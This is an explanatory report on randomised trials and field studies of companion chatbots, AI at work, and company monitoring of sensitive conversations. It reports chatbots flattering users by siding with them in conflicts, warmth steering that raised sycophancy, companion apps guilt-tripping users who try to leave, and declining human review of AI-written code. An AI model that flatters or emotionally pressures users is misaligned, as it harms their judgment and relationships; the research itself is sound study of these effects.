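In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions of it. With enough participants, lonely and contented people end up in every group in similar numbers, so a later difference between groups is probably due to the chatbot. Trials published since 2024 suggest that a conversation with a friendly chatbot eases loneliness for a short time. In trials lasting three or four weeks, researchers have found little or no change in loneliness or well-being, although people grew more attached to chatbots that behaved like friends. Chatbots that took the user's side in a quarrel made people less willing to apologise. All these results depend heavily on what the comparison group did instead.

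### Fifteen minutes with a companion

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues recruited 601 online workers in April 2023 and assigned each person one of five ways to spend 15 minutes. Some chatted with a talkative chatbot named Jessie, which ran on an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. A fifth group also chatted with Jessie, but the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

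| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the task. Including these people gave similar results. In the group with the disguised chatbot, the researchers also excluded the 63% who had not believed the story. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube was less than four points, with a few dozen people in each group. Its advantage over doing nothing was nearly 12 points, partly because people found it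 unpleasant to sit alone without a phone.

A year later the team ran a seven-day trial with a newer model that could remember earlier conversations. One group talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and the other only filled in a short daily questionnaire about loneliness. During the week, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, leaving 314 people, and 14% of the questionnaire group dropped out, leaving 362. In the published paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the team reports that people felt less lonely after their sessions throughout the week. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than how well the chatbot performed.

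The relief did not build up from one session to the next, as De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review of research on these apps. He also describes two trials by other teams. In a six-week trial, college students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one. In the other trial, loneliness fell less among people who texted a chatbot every day than among people who texted a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. These trials suggest that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness, at least for a few weeks, but not as much as talking to a new acquaintance.

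### Four weeks of ChatGPT, by voice or text

The 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of using ChatGPT and had no group without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking and three kinds of topic. Participants typed to ChatGPT, spoke to a version with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive voice. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped technology). Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

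The table gives the main differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score. The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups, and the last is only a correlation with how long people chose to talk.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
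| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are all small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot, which does not fit the simple view that intimate talk leads to dependence. The benefits of voice disappeared among people who used ChatGPT for longer.

The results for voice are also less reliable than those of randomised trials usually are. Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, but whether people typed or spoke affected how much time they spent. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day and talked to the expressive voice for 6.2, so someone who typed for six minutes was an unusually keen user, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical. Comparing the two brings back some of the selection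 bias that random assignment had removed.

On average across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Holidays or the season could have caused them.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The 155 people who finished were split almost equally between the two groups.

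The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire on friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). A large effect on loneliness within three weeks is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with a modest benefit or harm.

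One difference was that after one and two weeks, the Replika group more often said that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. The researchers interpret the answers as a desire to connect with other people, but they could also reflect an unmet need that the chatbot had stirred up or failed to satisfy.

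People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more effect on their social lives, mostly for the better, but they did not score higher on the social health questionnaire. Guingrich and Graziano did not assign people to see the chatbot as human, so the link with reported effects is a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot may give it generous ratings on every question. The 31 participants with more psychological difficulties did not report larger effects than the other 47 in the Replika group, though a difference could go undetected in groups this small.

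Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked whether people had kept up their activity. Of the 65 in each group who replied, 40 had continued with the word games and only 14 with Replika. Most people evidently did not find the chatbot hard to give up. But these participants had been paid to try it, whereas Replika's regular users had presumably gone looking for a companion.

### How to turn a model's warmth up and down

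Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of the long trials and varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely than anyone had before. They studied the effects of "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences of their own, reveal more about themselves over time and show interest in the user.

A developer can make a model behave this way with a written instruction to be warm, but a user can undo the instruction by asking for something else. When the researchers had simulated users ask the chatbot to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Shifts that large would have ruined a month-long comparison, so the team changed the model's internal calculations instead.

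A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They prepared about 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly reply and a detached reply to the same message. From these, they trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at one layer makes the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the detached reply more likely. As a formula,

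h′ = h + λv

where h stands for the model's own numbers, v is the steering vector, and λ works like the setting on a dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. Requests from simulated users to change its manner now had almost no effect. Raising λ also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People with a warmer chatbot therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more.

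Of the 2,028 British adults who answered the researchers' survey about companionship, 1,996 went on to talk to the chatbot in the main trial. The trial called for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 91% of those who began completed the month. In addition to the warmth setting, the researchers randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are weaker evidence than comparisons within each trial.

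### Appeal that faded and sadness that grew

The researchers mainly compared the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
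| Chatbot is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth made the chatbot more pleasant but no more useful, and much of the appeal wore off. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. They had grown a little tired of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older study with a similar pattern, in which 118 people talked to a chatbot named Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and found it less attractive over time.

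The moderate warmth setting of 0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. At the highest setting, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort many people feel with robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through something may likewise seem false to users.

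Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so it may reflect the approaching end of a daily routine as well as a deepening bond. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with warmer chatbots.

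Because people may exaggerate or hide their feelings in a questionnaire, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time but earned nothing extra. 44% said goodbye, and these people had reported much more sadness than the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

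This test only partly supports the idea that warmth creates attachment. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting but also frequent at the coldest, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. People can say goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment, and a curt reply to a polite goodbye is unpleasant.

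De Freitas cites an audit of five commercial companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty for neglecting the character. In an experiment with ordinary adults, such messages kept people talking longer.

Kirk and colleagues also found that after a month with a warm chatbot, participants rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious or having feelings. Most still thought that AI is not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is actually conscious or has feelings.

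### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a gambler, for example, can feel driven to keep playing even though the games give less pleasure than they used to.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. For warm chatbots, liking fell on average over the month while wanting rose. The researchers then estimated both trends for each participant.

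| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper treats wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern found in 23% of participants, as a possible early sign of dependence. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so even if these changes were unrelated, 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would be expected to show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting usually moved in the same direction. The table also counts very slight changes the same as large ones.

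The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed falling liking and rising wanting, an increase of about four percentage points. For every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, one more showed this pattern, an increase of about nine points. The second comparison is closer to how people use companion apps, which usually combine warmth with personal conversation.

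Even so, sadness at the end of a week is not craving, and it is even less like the loss of control that defines addiction. Participants had one short session each weekday, so the trial could not show whether those who wanted the chatbot more would have used it more. A smaller trial had a similar result. Guingrich and Graziano report that Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to daily social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

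### No better off after a month

Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation more than cold ones did, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the following weeks. To look for lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

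| Effect after a month, in standard deviations | Emotional health | Social health |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of cold (95% interval) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects of warmth. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the intervals do not rule out an effect that warm and cold chatbots share.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among people who had discussed personal matters than among those who had discussed politics, a small but statistically significant difference. This difference alone could mean either that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good.

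To distinguish between these, the researchers used the people who had only a single session as a rough control group. After a month, participants who had talked about personal matters were in about the same emotional health as this group, and those who had talked about politics were in slightly better health. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but were a missed opportunity. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. The result is also weak grounds for advising lonely people to discuss politics with a chatbot. The firmer conclusion is that a month of short emotional conversations did not bring the improvement that users might expect from how pleasant they found them.

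These results are compatible with the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured within minutes of a conversation, since Kirk and colleagues asked about people's lives more generally at the end of a month. A chatbot could cheer someone up every evening without changing how many friends they have or how they usually feel.

### Newer models seek relationships more

To compare commercial models with the trial's chatbot, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another language model scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like the trial's chatbot at a setting of about 0.3, not far from the 0.5 setting that attracted people most.

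The trend is based on single replies to messages that the researchers designed to bring out this behaviour, so it does not show how warm the models are in long conversations or in ordinary use, where the companies that run chatbots add their own instructions. But the researchers tested every model the same way, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact level of warmth.

Kirk and colleagues explain how the change could have happened without any company planning it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations. In the trial, warm chatbots' advantage was greatest in the first conversation and then shrank by more than half. A developer who relies on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month. The same training could favour flattery if people prefer advice that tells them they are right.

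### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done. On general questions about personal life, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

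The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 American adults. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows the effect of approval on scales from 1 to 7.

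| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and already had a view of what had happened, but they were still considerable for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

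Neither the tone of the reply nor its label changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Making a chatbot sound less friendly, or reminding users that it is a machine, would therefore probably not prevent the problem. The tone result also suggests that some of the attachment Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth could have come from agreement, because the warmer settings in their trial made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier.

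Participants preferred the chatbot that approved of them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues call this "dependence" in the paper's title, but they measured trust and the intention to return after one exchange, and did not observe whether anyone came to rely on a chatbot. The finding still matters for developers because training a model on users' ratings will tend to reward flattering replies.

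All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. Cheng and colleagues explain that a middle option was hard to construct because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody independently judged who had been at fault. A chatbot that approves of nearly everyone can't help people find out whether they should apologise, but some participants may have been right not to.

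### Years of use, children and rare reactions

In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants had at most twenty-one conversations of up to ten minutes each, or three and a half hours in total. A devoted user of a companion app can spend that long in a day. These trials would not have found any harm that appears only after months of heavy use, or only when a chatbot takes up evenings that a person used to spend with friends. They could also have missed benefits that take months to appear, such as the confidence to meet new people after practising on a chatbot.

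A trial lasting years would be hard to run because many people in the comparison group would start using chatbots on their own. The studies that cover a year, such as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, are observational. People's chatbot use can also change a lot in that time. About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again had stopped using chatbots altogether.

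The long trials studied adults, although companion use appears to be more common among teenagers. De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to apps that send hurt-sounding messages when a user leaves, because adolescents' sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. Results from British adults with an average interest in chatbots can't show whether this is true. Ethics committees would also be right to hesitate before approving a trial that gives 14-year-olds an artificial friend designed to make them attached.

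Severe reactions, such as a delusion that grows over weeks of conversation, are hard to detect in a trial of this size. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people used it only for technical problems. But if one user in 10,000 had a severe reaction, a trial of 1,996 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case. At that rate, 10,000 out of 100 million users would have one. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and many more to show that the chatbot had caused the reaction.

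## Experiments and field studies of chatbots at work

People with chatbots finish many work tasks faster, and programmers with AI tools produce far more code. About a quarter of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 were for work, so even small effects on how people work could add up. In several experiments, people who lost access to a chatbot did worse on their next tasks than people who never had one, although most tested people only minutes later. The best-documented problem in workplaces is that AI writes code faster than people can check it, and companies have started to leave more of the checking to AI.

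### Three studies from 2023

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. The others took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Professionals who did not know which texts involved ChatGPT scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most.

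Most participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment hardly changed what ChatGPT wrote. A third submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Their edited texts earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output. Light editing was reasonable here because the tasks did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. In an ordinary job, the same habit would let factual mistakes through, but the experiment cannot show how often because it did not measure accuracy.

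The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. During text chats, it suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour after two months, while those without it needed eight to ten months. Agents with more than a year's experience resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that average customer satisfaction hardly changed. It also found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of the best agents.

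Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also set a business problem they had chosen because GPT-4 tended to give a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

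All three studies used models that are long out of date. The support assistant was running in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In the 2023 experiments, people asked for a text and got one back, whereas a coding agent can now work through a whole task without supervision. The size of the old effects is therefore a poor guide to the effects of current tools, and the problem that GPT-4 failed to solve may well be easy for a current model. People could still make the consultants' mistake with better models, because they have less reason to look for errors as errors become rarer.

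### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

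To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so it could be due to better models or something unrelated to AI. The exact effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

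The company does not seem to have met its target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. But conditions there were unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. Even so, the gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits an earlier trial by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers working on open-source software were 19% slower with AI.

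### Much more code, slightly more software

Writing more code does not lead to a proportional increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

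| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, so most of the 180% increase came from the newer agents. Releases rose by only 30%, although Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day.

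Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing. How well extra code can make up for scarce human work depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. That is low. In a simplified version with one stage, where code (X) and human work (H) have equal weight, output is

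Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because output would then depend entirely on how much work people could do.

After mid-2025, more new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. These figures leave out software that companies build for themselves.

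The steps that people still do in software development limit the benefits of AI-written code, but they also slow the spread of its mistakes. A company under pressure to produce more has a reason to remove these steps.

### Who checks the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company used AI reviewers to make up much of the difference.

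| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

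The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40% because output grew. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and people were looking at less of the code. Neither measure would detect a program that was slowly becoming too complicated to maintain.

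Human review of code has also declined at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code projects from 224 such organisations. From early 2024 to June 2026, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others.

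Some of the "others" probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The drop in comments could be harmless if AI tools now remove small faults before a person sees the code. If the drop means that people understand less of the code they approve, it matters more at these organisations than at most software companies, because their code can include software that trains and tests later AI systems.

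### Letting AI check AI

Less human review need not make checking worse, because an AI reviewer can go through every line of every change, which busy colleagues rarely do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of developers had no experience of AI review. The most common use, reported by 79%, was to help a person understand a change. Only 13% to 23%, depending on the task, had AI write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that people took up AI review because they had too many changes to read.

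A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faulty code changes and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of the faulty changes (0.1 × 0.2) get past both. If the human also misses everything the AI misses, 10% do. The same calculation applies when one model reviews another model's code, and similar models are more likely to miss the same faults. Running the program on test cases is a more independent check, unless the model that got the task wrong also wrote the tests.

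Firms that use the same model may also share its mistakes, and each would see only its own case. In separate experiments, some professionals submitted ChatGPT's text almost unchanged and some consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer, which suggests that users would let many such errors pass. Neither experiment tracked errors across firms, so it is unknown how often firms share them.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. People could also check a random sample of the changes that AI reviewers approve. Checking one in 50 would take little work and give a running estimate of how many faults get through, provided the checkers can still recognise a fault.

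### How people do when the chatbot is gone

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn to recognise faults when AI helps them. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use AI while learning an unfamiliar code library (a collection of ready-made functions). According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was small and participants were just starting to learn the skill, so the study cannot show that experienced programmers forget what they know.

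Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5, which had each solution ready. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The second experiment repeated this but added an initial ability test, and the third used reading comprehension.

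| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved (had AI / never had AI) | Skipped (had AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a starting test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers fixed this in the second experiment, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

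In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. They also earned the same pay however many problems they solved, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the tool. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

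*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but worse afterwards on their own. A version designed to guide students through the work largely removed the harm. The 2026 paper also describes research lasting several weeks, in which people were more accurate while they had AI help, but their accuracy on new items straight after using it declined from week to week.

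Managers may find it hard to notice such a loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask AI for help in the middle part. Those who asked for help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who did not, though weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they later did without it, so an employer who sees only assisted work will tend to overrate what staff can do alone.

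Customer-support agents showed the opposite pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond looked at how agents performed when their AI assistant broke down. Those who had used it for a month were about as fast as before they had it, and those who had used it for three months were faster. Most of the improvement was among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but the result makes sense because the agents still had to run each conversation and could see how customers reacted to a suggested reply. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem gets no practice with fractions.

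### When a lost skill does harm

A lower score without a tool does harm only if people have to work without the tool or need the skill for something else. The best-known example from medicine involves not a chatbot but software that marks suspicious spots on video during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the software came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in procedures done without the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

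If the doctors' skill fell, they missed an adenoma in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why critics doubt that it fell. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have reduced both.

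Hospitals could avoid the problem by using the software every time, if it works. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that an earlier randomised trial found that this type of software did not improve detection. A hospital could therefore end up with less attentive doctors and no improvement in detection to compensate.

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled research on earlier technologies found evidence against lasting harm. Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others. A calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. This argument is strong for schools but weaker for the adults Liu and colleagues studied, most of whom presumably learned fractions long ago and may never need algebra again.

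Debugging is harder to give up, because people need it to check delegated work. A company can probably let its staff forget how to write routine code if enough of them can still tell when code is wrong. Research cited by He and colleagues finds this ability mainly among experienced developers, who learned their trade by writing code themselves. It is unclear whether beginners who delegate most of their coding can acquire it another way. If they can't, companies may not notice until their experienced staff leave.

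### Going back to work without AI

A company could struggle to work without AI even if nobody had lost any skill. Access can end suddenly, as it did for ChatGPT users in Italy in 2023. At the company whose output doubled, AI wrote about 90% of code changes by April 2026, and the code had grown from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in just over two years. Developers who returned to their old pace would make half as many changes to a much larger program, parts of which no person had reviewed.

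The company would find it easier to survive losing one supplier. During the study, it switched from one AI coding tool, Cursor, to another, Claude Code, and its output kept rising. It had come to depend on AI coding tools in general more than on any one of them. Switching offers less protection if both tools run on the same model, or if the new tool is much worse at maintaining code that the old one wrote.

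## Company monitoring of troubling conversations

Surveys and trials with a few thousand participants include too few affected users to reveal much about a problem that affects one user in 1,000. Companies that run chatbots can search their own conversations for such problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people the chatbot harmed or helped. Both companies rely on automated classifiers, whose mistakes matter most when a problem is rare, and outsiders can check little of the work.

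### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations involving psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and elation), suicidal planning, and emotional reliance. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, duties or well-being. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

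| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

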